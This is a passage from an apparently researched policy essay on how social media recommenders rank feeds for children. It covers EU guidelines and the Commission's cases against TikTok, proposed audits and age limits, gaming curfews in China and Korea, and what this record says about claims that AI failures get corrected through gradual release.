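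Meta describes ranking differently for different feeds. In *Facebook Video AI system*, Meta says it orders videos by predicting which ones a person is most likely to engage with. In *Facebook Reels AI system*, it says it looks for the reels that people will find most "relevant and valuable", which fits the addition of survey answers. But Meta describes the last step only as calculating a relevance score, so readers can't tell how much the survey prediction contributes to it.

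YouTube said in 2021 that it had trained a model on survey responses to predict how everyone would answer. It did not say how much the prediction counted in ranking.

### How much money would a company lose?

The published results suggest that modest changes to ranking do little to reduce engagement. On X, people whose feeds Stray and colleagues altered spent more time there, so X's own ranking may not have been the best even for X. Meta's survey terms also increased engagement. William Brady, who led the Bluesky study, argues in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that maximising short-term engagement has been very profitable but is starting to bring diminishing returns.

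There is reason to expect larger changes to hurt a platform's business more. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version of the X experiment, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. None of the academic trials measured advertising revenue, and the extensions didn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

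Companies also choose which experiments to publish and which changes to launch. Meta says that every use of its survey model that it tested and deployed improved retention. A change that made users better off but brought them back less often would have been much less likely to make that list. Companies sometimes accept a small loss, as Instagram did when it gave up a little viewing time to show people posts that interested them more. Facebook's refusal to extend its 2020 repairs suggests that their tolerance for such losses is limited. Without outside pressure, they will probably correct only the part of the failure that also drives users away.

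### Whose preference counts for a 12-year-old?

None of these trials shows what a different ranking would do for children. The participants in the two browser-extension experiments were adults, and neither Meta's survey tests nor Northwestern's account of the Bluesky study gives results for minors. The main outcome in the academic trials was also hostility between political parties, rather than eating disorders or self-harm.

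Survey answers from children would be especially sparse. If a company collected 5,000 answers a day and one in fifty came from someone aged 13 to 15, it would have 100 a day from that age group, spread over every subject that interests them. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same survey model performed better for some users than for others, so a model trained mostly on adults' answers might do badly for a 13-year-old. A 12-year-old who lied about her age to join would be even harder to serve, because the company would count her answers as an older person's.

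Better data wouldn't settle whose wishes should count. The two-selves model gives priority to the reflective self, but a 12-year-old may not yet know how an hour of scrolling will leave her feeling. In distress, she might ask for more of the posts that harm her. Her parents could set the values for her feed, and many would choose well, but a girl looking for support she can't get at home would then lose it.

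A sensible compromise would let a child's own answers decide between football and astronomy, or between two comedians, because she knows best what she enjoys. But her answers shouldn't be able to raise the ranking of posts that promote self-harm. Some depressive or body-focused posts are harmless once but not fifty times, so the platform could limit how many of them she sees in a week. YouTube researchers have described a related approach for users in general, which aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of people most exposed to it. Most alternatives tested so far try to improve the average feed, but the few children who most need a different ranking have feeds that are far from average.

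## Could a regulator require a different objective and check it?

No government has yet told a platform what its feed must maximise, but the European Commission has come close. In 2025 it told platforms which evidence about a child their feeds should prioritise, and in November 2026 it accused TikTok of relying on the wrong kind of evidence.

### What children say and what they watch

Under Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms that children can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, unless a small company runs the platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) explain how it expects platforms to do this.

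The guidelines divide the information a recommender can use into two kinds. "Implicit engagement-based signals" are guesses about what a child likes, based on behaviour such as viewing time and clicks. "Explicit user-provided signals" are preferences the child expresses, for example by choosing topics, answering a survey or pressing "not interested". Platforms should prioritise explicit signals. They should use implicit signals only after assessing whether that is in the child's best interests, and they shouldn't draw on most of what the child does in the app or on anything the child does outside it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, calls this the first regulatory framework to distinguish the two.

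A platform that followed this advice fully would be correcting the ranking objective itself, because a child's stated preferences would count for more than how long she looked at a post. The guidelines also cover repetition, which Ofcom's code barely addresses. Under the guidelines, platforms should act against recommendations that could harm a child "particularly when encountered repeatedly", such as posts about dieting. They should also make sure that when a child reports a post, the effect on her feed lasts.

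But the guidelines don't say how much priority is enough, and the two categories overlap. A user likes a post on purpose, so a company could argue that a like is an explicit signal, and it might say the same of a comment. If it won that argument, it could keep the formula from the earlier worked example, which counted only likes and comments, and say that it already ranked by explicit signals.

Stephan Dreyer, a German media law scholar, describes the guidelines as legally non-binding in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. They do bind the Commission to some extent, because it has said it will apply them when judging whether a platform complies with Article 28. It did so in July 2026, citing them in a preliminary finding about TikTok's settings for minors' accounts. A company that follows every recommendation can still be in breach, whereas one that adopts Ofcom's code counts as complying. Only the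 EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret Article 28.

### The cases against TikTok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) presents its preliminary findings on endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. Investigators concluded that TikTok had ignored obvious signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. They thought its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service by adding real breaks, phasing out endless scrolling and adapting the recommender, but it didn't say what the recommender should do instead.

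The European Commission was more specific on 6 November. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which watching one sad video leads to more of them. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time. Officials said they were "addressing a business model" and that, as far as they knew, no regulator anywhere had taken such a case before.

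The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, so the company can't fix the problem by removing more posts. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they analysed about 20,000 videos and internal documents. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while, and that TikTok's system for breaking up runs of similar videos, which it calls dispersion, was ineffective.

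TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see. Its own risk report gives little support to that defence. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok never states in the report how many similar videos in a row it tolerates. TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide and self-harm as evidence that the remaining risk is moderate. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works.

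The Commission has so far issued three preliminary findings and no fine. TikTok still had to respond formally to the latest one in mid-November, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Dittmer, who writes about Amnesty International's research on TikTok, welcomes the case but thinks the law puts regulators at a disadvantage, because they have to prove that a company's measures are inadequate without having set clear standards first.

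### Bills in Brussels and rules in Beijing

The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published in September 2026, would supply some of those standards. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that, besides a minimum age, the Act contains binding design rules that would protect all users except those a platform has established are over 18. Reports differ on how it would change ranking. Martin writes that platforms could not rely "solely" on engagement signals when recommending posts to children. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) says they would have to stop using implicit engagement signals for minors altogether.

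The word "solely" could decide whether the rule has any effect. In the worked example, adding the survey term with a weight of 1 left the order of the posts unchanged, with the provocation still first. That formula would satisfy the weaker version of the rule because it no longer relies solely on engagement. The stronger version would remove viewing time and clicks from the ranking of children's feeds, although companies would still argue about likes. Members of the European Parliament have already called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, in the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. Parliament and the member states must both approve the bill.

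The Digital Fairness Act is a separate consumer protection bill that would also benefit adults. The Commission proposed it on 11 November. Neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position by the next day, when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) described the bill. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let people turn off addictive features. Isola expected this to cover autoplay and endless scrolling. A user could then stop the next video from starting by itself, but the platform could still use the same formula to choose that video.

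China's 2022 rules on algorithmic recommendation went further. They forbid companies to set up models that induce addiction or excessive spending, or to use recommendations to get minors hooked. Companies must let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and delete the interest tags a platform has attached to them. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the internet regulator and submit a self-assessment.

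On paper, the Chinese rules limit what a recommender may maximise, for adults as well as children. Outsiders can't tell how much difference this has made. The regulator publishes short descriptions of the registered algorithms but not the self-assessments, and ordinary fines are at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a trivial sum for a large platform. In 2025 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, published an explanation of its ranking, which uses the same basic formula as X and Instagram. The rules also tell companies to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy", which in practice means what the Communist Party approves of.

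### Proposals aimed at the objective

*Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, is the most developed proposal for regulating the objective without dictating which posts rank highest. Its central idea is long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match what people want for themselves when they think about it. Platforms would offer a feed designed to promote long-term user value and give it to minors by default. They would also disclose the data and weights their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value, and which metrics they use to judge their product teams.

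The last of these disclosures may be the most useful. A published weight can be out of date within days, but a team whose yearly target is minutes of viewing will keep adjusting the weights to produce more minutes.

The report also proposes holdouts, in which a platform would keep a random group of users on a different ranking for at least a year and publish how they fared compared with everyone else. A shorter experiment can mislead, as Facebook's test without quality terms did in its first month.

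Holdouts can also do harm. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review which found that he had been in a control group. TikTok had withheld from this group, about 10% of users, changes designed to stop repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A regulator that required holdouts should therefore reverse the design for children, so that everyone gets the protections and the small group gets a ranking that is, if anything, more cautious.

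Published outcome measures for minors would show whether any of this helped. TikTok could easily report use at night and how often people open the app, the two signs the Commission says it ignored, because it already has the data. Averages would hide the children in most trouble, so a platform should also report how many videos about depression or dieting it recommended in a week to the 5% of teenagers who were shown the most.

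Taxing advertising is a less direct approach. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50% tax on large companies' revenue from digital advertising. But if advertising is a company's only income, a flat tax doesn't change which feed earns the most. Suppose an engagement feed earns $10 per user each month and a better feed earns $8. After the tax they earn $5 and $4, so the company keeps the engagement feed.

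The tax matters if the better feed also earns money from a source other than advertising. Suppose some users would pay for it, adding an average of $1.50 per user in subscriptions. Before the tax, the better feed earns $9.50, which is still less than the engagement-driven feed earns. After the tax, it earns $4 from advertising and $1.50 from subscriptions, compared with $5 for the engagement-driven feed. So the effect depends on whether people will pay, and few 14-year-olds have much money to spend.

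### An audit that could catch a new label

Suppose a law requires platforms to let children's stated preferences outweigh their viewing time, and a company announces that it has complied. The company may have changed the objective, or it may only have renamed its engagement score "relevance" or added a filter for the videos that regulators complain about. An auditor could tell these cases apart by creating a conflict between what a child says she wants and what she watches.

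The auditor would open many accounts registered to 15-year-olds and press "not interested" on the first ten sad videos each one received. Half the accounts would then play every sad video to the end, and the other half would skip them at once. The metric is the share of sad videos in the next 200 recommendations to the accounts that watched, minus the share for the accounts that skipped. If the shares were 30% and 8%, the gap would be 22 percentage points. Every account gave the same "not interested" feedback, so the gap measures how far viewing time overrides that feedback.

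The auditor would repeat the test with a subject that no safety team would filter, such as celebrity gossip. In the invented figures below, the gaps before the law took effect were 22 points for sad videos and 24 for gossip.

| What the company did | Gap for sad videos | Gap for gossip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed its score and kept the weights | 22 points | 24 points | Fail |
| Filtered out most sad videos | 3 points | 24 points | Fail |
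| Let stated preferences outweigh viewing time | 3 points | 4 points | Pass |

The company that added a filter has made its feed safer, and a regulator enforcing a content constraint should be satisfied. But the gossip accounts show that its ranking still follows viewing time where no filter applies.

The test would need a large sample because even identical accounts get very different feeds. If the standard deviation between accounts were 10 points, 85 accounts in each of the four groups would measure each gap to within about 3 points. The platform would fail if either measured gap plus that margin reached 10 points. Requiring a gap of zero would be too strict, because how long someone watches is evidence of what she would say if asked.

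Under this rule, an unclear result counts against the company. This is consistent with a report for the Commission, summarised in MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), which recommends that companies have to show their services are safe for minors.

A platform might recognise test accounts and show them a tame feed, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. The auditor would therefore also need logs from a random sample of real teenagers' sessions, with names removed. For each session, the company would record the candidate posts, every prediction and weight, the version of the formula, anything the teenager had said about similar posts, and the final order.

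The auditor could then recalculate the scores to check that the declared formula produced the feed. Next, the auditor could delete the stated-preference term and recalculate the order. If the top ten posts hardly ever change, the term has almost no effect on what users see. In the worked example, deleting the survey term does not change the order when its weight is 1, but puts the provocation back in first place when its weight is 2.

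The auditor would have to repeat the test without warning, perhaps every three months for two years, because later retuning can gradually weaken a change's effect, as it did on Instagram.

### What the objections leave standing

Companies change their weights constantly, so a rule about weights would be out of date before anyone could enforce it. That is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone. Testing what the feed does is less affected, because the conflict test doesn't require knowing the weights. In the TikTok case, a Commission official told reporters that investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm." Slow enforcement is a bigger difficulty. The Commission spent two and a half years building its methods, and by the time it reaches a final decision, TikTok may be running a very different feed from the one investigators tested.

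Regulators don't know what a good feed is, and neither do the companies, but regulators can still forbid particular failures. For example, they could require that "not interested" outweigh viewing time without deciding whether astronomy is better than football. Such a rule works for children who know what they want to avoid, but not for a girl in distress who asks for more posts about self-harm. In her case, somebody has to decide which requests the feed should refuse.

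That decision raises the most serious worry about free speech, because a government that can order a platform to rank some subjects lower can use the power against its critics. China's rules combine protection from addiction with promotion of official opinion. The best response is to regulate the kind of signal used for ranking, not the subject of the content. A rule about viewing time treats a socialist's videos and a nationalist's the same way. That might also help the rule in American courts, although a company could still argue that choosing the ranking weights is its own speech.

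The reply doesn't cover lists of harmful subjects, and the EU's guidelines contain one. Few people would object to the list including content that glorifies mental illness, but "radicalisation content" is much easier to interpret too broadly. The Commission also keeps its specific testing methods confidential so that platforms can't prepare for them. This is sensible, but it makes the problem worse because the public can't check whether the tests treat political opinions evenly. Courts could review the methods in private. A regulator independent of the government would also help, whereas the Commission is the EU's executive.

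The hardest objection is that a platform will pass the conflict test but miss its purpose. A company could act on every press of the "not interested" button and still rank everything else by viewing time. Few children use such controls, so most of their feeds would stay much the same. The auditor could close this loophole by deleting the stated-preference term from the logs of teenagers who never press the button.

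The company could then influence the preferences that children express. After every gripping video, the app might ask "Want more like this?" above a large bright button. Children would tap it most often after the videos that had held their attention longest. The taps would count as explicit signals under the guidelines, so the company could weight them heavily and pass every part of the audit with a feed still built to hold attention.

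A regulator could ban that prompt, but the company could design another. Independent surveys would be harder to manipulate but would produce far too few answers to rank each child's feed. The usual fallback is to measure long-term outcomes that a company can't easily fake, such as whether teenagers sleep better. But broad measures such as well-being have barely moved even after large changes to ranking, so a regulator could wait years for a clear result while the company kept adjusting the feed. None of these measures would be enough on its own, and combining them would make evasion harder but still possible.

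## Do age limits help or delay a change in ranking?

A regulator would need years to make platforms rank by something better than engagement and verify the change. A girl who is 12 now could be 16 by then, which is a good reason to keep her off the platforms in the meantime. But a ban could also speed up or delay the change in ranking by changing the incentives of companies and legislators.

### If every age check worked

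Suppose no child under 16 could open an account on a large platform or watch videos there without one. Most platforms already set a minimum age of 13, so a perfect limit would remove the 13- to 15-year-olds who are allowed to join and the younger children who get in anyway. The platforms' recommenders could not show these children a series of self-harm videos, strangers could not message them there, and they would have one less reason to stay up late.

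Children have a stronger claim to this protection than adults, partly because adolescents find it harder to regulate their emotions. They are also less free to leave, because a 13-year-old who gives up Instagram may lose touch with her classmates, while an adult usually has other ways to see friends.

Jonathan Haidt bases much of his case for a minimum age of 16 on a collective action problem. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that parents allow accounts largely because other parents have, and that children want accounts because their classmates have them. Nearly everyone can therefore end up with an arrangement few would have chosen, and a common minimum age lets them all leave it at once.

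### Paying for everyone to quit

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this argument on more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much they would have to pay each student to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They would later draw a price at random. If a student had asked for $50, she could take $60 and quit if the draw was $60, but would keep her account if it was $40. She had no reason to exaggerate, because her answer affected only whether she got the offer, not its size.

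The researchers then asked how much she would need to be paid to quit if they were also asking the other participants at her university to quit. Finally, they asked how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants there, including her, to quit together.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Users want $55 | Users want $47 |
| Quitting when others get the same request | Users want $39 | Users want $37 |
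| All participants quit | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |
| All participants quit, counting non-users' answers too | Students would pay $43 | Students would pay $9 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the results, describes a trap in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Among users who wanted the app gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of students said they would rather live without a maps app, which has no social side.

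Students disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to quit, so a collective exit would have gone against the wishes of many of the rest. On TikTok, 60% of users would have paid for four weeks without it, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some of them may just have wanted a month off. The amounts reflect what students expected from leaving together, not how they felt afterwards, and all the students were at least 18. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the idea.

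The experiment compared TikTok with no TikTok and did not test a version that ranked videos differently. A better ranking might remove some of the pressure, since a recommender can promote the posts that people would most hate to miss, but it wouldn't remove all of it. An age limit can help a girl without an account in a way that no change to the ranking could. Even if a platform ranked posts by whether they were worth users' time, she would still miss what her friends were talking about, and perhaps more of what she missed would be worthwhile.

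Bursztyn and colleagues think their results add to the case for restricting children's use. For adults, they prefer rules about design to broad bans, because many people want the platforms to exist. They suggest that regulators look at features whose main effect is to disadvantage people who stay away. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads.

### The feed on her sixteenth birthday

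When the girl turns 16, she can join a platform that still ranks by engagement, and its ranking will soon adjust to what holds her attention. She is joining three years later than the old minimum age allowed, which may help her a great deal, but she will be a minor for two more years. Her parents and older brother have been using the same engagement-ranked platform throughout.

The value of an age limit depends largely on whether waiting prevents the harm or only postpones it. Nobody yet has data on children who reached 16 under a well-enforced social media ban, but two Asian countries have limited minors' gaming long enough for researchers to measure what followed.

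### What happened when China and South Korea limited gaming

In November 2019, China capped minors' online gaming at 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. Since September 2021, they may play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players must register with an official ID, and games log minors out when their time is up. Like a social media ban, these rules apply to a whole age group at once and leave adults' games unchanged.

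In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined seven billion hours of play on games that use Unity, a common development tool. They counted an account as playing heavily in any week when it played for more than four hours a day on six days. The share of accounts playing heavily rose from 0.77% in the 11 weeks before China's 2019 playtime limit to 0.88% in the 11 weeks after. Several countries without such a limit had larger rises.

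The records didn't include players' ages, though. Tencent, a large Chinese gaming company, has reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games, so a large fall in children's playing time could easily go unnoticed in the total. Unity's figures also come mainly from small studios, which may have ignored the rule or gained players whom the big companies turned away.

Studies that recorded age suggest the stricter 2021 limit did reduce gaming. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used a national survey to compare high school students under 18 with those aged 18 and 19, before and after the change. Relative to the older students, minors cut their daily internet use by about 56 minutes, from an average of 259. The share who played any games fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%.

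In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of about 11. Their daily gaming fell from 60 minutes to 44, and 93.6% said they complied with the limit of three hours a week. These results are hard to reconcile, because the limit works out to about 26 minutes a day. Children may have spent some of the extra time on offline games, which the limit doesn't cover, and some may not have admitted to breaking the rule.

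There are many ways to get around the policy. In *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) mention registering with a parent's ID, buying an account and getting a relative's face past the scan. In their own survey of 459 rural adolescents, those they classed as addicted cut their gaming from 3.5 hours a week to 2.6 over a year, and their addiction scores fell sharply. But the study had no comparison group, and people chosen for unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average next time anyway.

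Wang found that less gaming brought students no measurable gain in study time, grades or health, and their self-reported well-being fell slightly. This counts against the argument that children benefit much more if they all stop together, because Chinese minors all lost weekday gaming together. But it isn't a strong test, because the survey included fewer than 1,000 students of the right age in each round, the comparison spanned the pandemic, and games probably cause less worry about bodies and popularity than Instagram does.

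Wang also looked at what happened when the limit stopped applying. In January 2022, 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou sat the same mock exam. Some had turned 18 in the previous few months and had since been allowed to play as much as they liked. If the limit had been helping, their marks should have fallen slightly with each extra day without it. Wang found no reliable effect across the city, but marks did fall modestly after the cutoff among students on the academic track and in areas where more people had internet access. The limit may have helped those students, but only while it applied to them.

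South Korea had a much weaker rule, which from November 2011 barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) compared about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or under with about 102,000 older ones, using annual surveys from 2011 to 2015. In 2012, the younger group's daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes relative to the older group's. By 2014 the difference was no longer significant, and the researchers found no effect on sleep or internet addiction. *Protecting Consumers from Themselves*, a study of individual gamers' records, found that average gamers played less under the rule while the heaviest gamers played more.

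Korean ministries decided to abolish the curfew after ten years because it had no positive effect and no longer suited how children played, according to Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children*. According to ungovr's *South Korea*, the National Assembly passed the repeal in November 2021 and left parents to decide on limits to playing time. The curfew's failure is weak evidence against a full ban, since many teenagers would have been asleep during those six hours anyway.

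None of this research examined whether studios redesigned their games. But *Protecting Consumers from Themselves* found that the Korean rule had a negligible effect on revenue, so the rule gave companies little financial reason to redesign them.

### Do lost users put pressure on a company?

Supporters of bans argue that platforms will take children's safety more seriously if they lose young users. So far the losses have been small. Levine (2026) reported for Bloomberg that Snapchat had removed about 400,000 accounts because of Australia's ban. Its daily users worldwide had fallen by 3 million to 474 million at the end of 2025, according to the same report. Even if all the removed accounts' owners had used Snapchat every day, they would have made up less than 0.1% of its daily users and about 13% of the fall. The company's revenue rose by 10%.

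The pressure on companies will grow if Britain and the EU introduce bans too. Children who join a platform later may also use it less as adults, which would lose the company much more revenue than it now earns from advertising to them. The companies' lawsuits against age limits suggest that they take the threat seriously.

Losing users gives a company a reason to change its ranking only if the change would bring them back, which it wouldn't under an unconditional ban. Australia's ban depends partly on a service's design, but a service can't escape it just by ranking personalised recommendations better. It would have to remove them and make other changes.

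A large platform would probably lose too much revenue if it gave up recommendations for everyone to get its under-16s back. Instagram users spent 10% less time on the app when they had a mostly chronological feed. If revenue fell in line with time spent, under-16s would have to bring in more than 11% as much as everyone else for the company to come out ahead. With the 20% drop on Facebook, they would have to bring in more than 25% as much. Games are only a rough guide to social media, but Tencent's figure for minors' playing time works out at about 7% of adults' time, even though it covers everyone under 18.

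A separate app for children would be cheaper, because adults could keep their recommendations. A legislature could also change the exemption to let under-16s use any service whose feed for them passed an independent test, such as the one described earlier that compares what a child says she wants with what she watches. A company could then win back its young users by changing the ranking for them, without giving up personalisation. Adults would keep the old ranking unless the company found it easier to run one system for everybody.

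In June 2026, Snapchat stopped publicly showing videos that 13- to 15-year-olds post to Spotlight, its public video feed (Stan, 2026, *Snapchat makes under-16s' Spotlight videos friends-only*). These users could previously post there anonymously, but now only their friends can see their videos, which no longer show favourite counts. Social Media Today guessed that looming bans made the decision easier, since Snapchat might lose these users anyway. Snapchat said that younger teenagers should have a more private way to share. The change limits who sees their videos but doesn't affect how Snapchat ranks the videos it shows them.

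It didn't spare Snapchat from the ban planned in Britain either. Five days later, ministers announced that they would follow the Australian model, and the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) lists Snapchat among the platforms that model covers. A company hoping to earn an exemption by protecting children better would have learned that it couldn't.

A lawsuit has changed a feed more directly. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 29 US attorneys general that it had protected teenagers inadequately. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that, as part of the agreement, Instagram is giving American 13- to 17-year-olds the option of a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Parents who supervise an account can make that feed the default. This is still an opt-out, but it is available to 13-year-olds, whom Instagram can't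 lawfully allow to have accounts in Australia.

### Who builds a feed for children who aren't allowed in?

Critics of bans worry that they weaken companies' incentive to make feeds safer for teenagers. A company that may admit 14-year-olds is responsible for what it shows them. Under a ban, it has to remove any user it finds to be 14, so it can't openly offer her a safer feed. A product team would have trouble justifying a year's work on feeds for users who are officially banned, even though Australia's surveys found that many of them are still on the platforms.

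Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* records a related concern, raised by a Senate committee two weeks before Australia's ban began, that platforms would stop providing accounts designed for young people, such as Instagram accounts with direct messages switched off. That risk is real for under-16s in Australia but smaller for older teenagers, who are still allowed accounts. A company that builds a teenage version for the United States can also use it elsewhere at little extra cost.

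Colette Collins-Walsh, head of UK affairs at the British children's charity 5Rights, makes a broader objection in the charity's *UK moves to tackle addictive features*. She says that bans and curfews manage children's exposure to risk but "do nothing to incentivise change" in the industry. Other child-safety charities that had campaigned for tougher rules warned that a blanket ban could backfire (Constantin, 2026, *UK under-16 social media ban*). Collins-Walsh is nearly right about an unconditional ban, which gives a company no reward for improving its feed. But a ban can give companies an incentive if a government can credibly threaten to extend it to 16- and 17-year-olds unless their feeds improve.

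Rys Farthing, who gave evidence to the Australian committee, wanted the law to address the risks that platforms create, including how a recommender prioritises posts, rather than who the user is. Farthing also said the two approaches could "go hand in hand". The dispute is therefore partly about which should come first, because parliaments' time and voters' patience are limited. Johanna Weaver of the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian research organisation, warned the committee that people might see the ban as "job done".

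Supporters of age limits can reasonably reply that, in practice, a platform can't rank differently for children until it knows which users are children. New York's rules on feeds need age checks for this reason. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications on age checks and pointed out that services use them to decide what people may see as well as whether they may join. A ban that forces companies to build reliable checks could therefore make a better feed for children possible later.

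How much an age limit helps depends on what the age checks record. If a check records only that someone has reached 16, the platform can't use it to identify the 17-year-olds who should get a different feed from adults. Ma and colleagues also found that researchers rarely identify who is responsible when a system wrongly shuts a child out. A platform could improve its ranking for everyone without checking anyone's age.

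### Both countries went on to regulate feeds

Weaver's fear hasn't come true in Australia. Less than a year after the ban took effect, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which leads to a choice of feed for people aged 16 and over. Britain announced its ban in June 2026 and said a month later that personalised feeds would be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. Both measures suggest that bans don't use up all the political will for regulating platforms.

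This doesn't show that the bans helped. In 2024, the year Parliament passed the ban, the Australian government announced a duty of care that an independent review of the Online Safety Act had recommended. It probably would have introduced some version of the duty even without the ban. In Britain, ministers consulted on a minimum age and addictive design together, so both measures came out of one process. Nine in ten parents in that consultation backed a ban, according to the UK government. Such widespread concern could easily have produced both policies without either leading to the other.

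The dates also fit the critics' view. Australia's ban became law in 2024, while the duty of care took until November 2026, perhaps because the ban took up time and attention that the government would otherwise have spent on the duty. But a duty covering every design feature is much harder to draft than a minimum age, so the delay might have been just as long without a ban.

Several governments have regulated feeds without banning accounts first. New York and California passed their feed laws in 2024. The European Commission told platforms which signals to prioritise for children in July 2025, more than a year before it proposed a minimum age. Britain's codes on recommenders came into force that month, nearly a year before ministers announced the ban. Governments therefore do not need a ban before they can regulate feeds, though a ban might still speed up regulation in a country where voters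 want quick action.

Evidence from a few countries over two years can't settle whether age limits help or delay a change in ranking. Internal company records might be better evidence of whether a ban leads anyone inside a platform to propose a different ranking. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can now demand board minutes and emails, so it could look for such proposals and for managers' reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

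## What does this record show about the claim that AI failures get corrected?

AI companies claim that releasing newer AI systems gradually lets people notice what goes wrong and fix it. Recommender systems are a useful check on this claim because they were among the first AI systems that billions of people used every day. People noticed problems with feeds early, but most of what governments have done since then doesn't change the ranking objective. Chatbots have a shorter record, which so far includes one quick repair and a growing number of age limits.

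### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls this approach iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to experience the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all mental tasks at least as well as a person.) Its *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

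The claim that AI failures get corrected includes two predictions, that developers will build safer systems and that society will adapt to the ones it has. A country that keeps children off a feed has adapted to it, even if nobody fixes how the feed ranks posts. Australia's ban is therefore stronger evidence that society adapts than that developers build safer systems.

OpenAI doesn't promise that every failure will be fixable. It tests models before release, says it may limit risky ones to trusted users, and warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. But releasing systems early is a good way to make them safe only if failures get corrected fairly often and fairly fast.

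Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company's post inclined it to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence can be hard to get. The largest social media platforms have ranked feeds by engagement for years, and researchers still can't say how much of teenagers' distress comes from ranking.

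### Fourteen years of warnings about feeds

To correct a failure, someone has to notice it, trace it to a cause and change the cause. The table sorts the main events in the history of feeds by these three steps.

| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | YouTube stops ranking by clicks alone and adds watch time | Changed the cause |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg writes that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of Facebook's rules | Noticed |
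| 2020 | Meta's researchers warn that Instagram's Explore page can lead users deep into harmful content | Noticed and partly traced |
| 2020 | Facebook cuts the weight on reshares | Changed part of the cause |
| 2021 | Newspapers report on Facebook's internal documents | The public noticed |
| 2024 | New York and California pass laws on minors' personalised feeds | Restricted the data |
| July 2025 | Britain's rules on harmful posts begin | Filtered the content |
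| July 2025 | The European Commission asks platforms to prioritise what children say they want | Asked for a change in the cause |
| December 2025 | Australia's under-16 ban begins | Restricted access |
| November 2026 | The Commission accuses TikTok of relying on signals such as viewing time | Tried to change the cause |

Companies were good at noticing failures. YouTube saw misleading thumbnails spread, and Meta's researchers described Instagram's problems a year before the public read about them.

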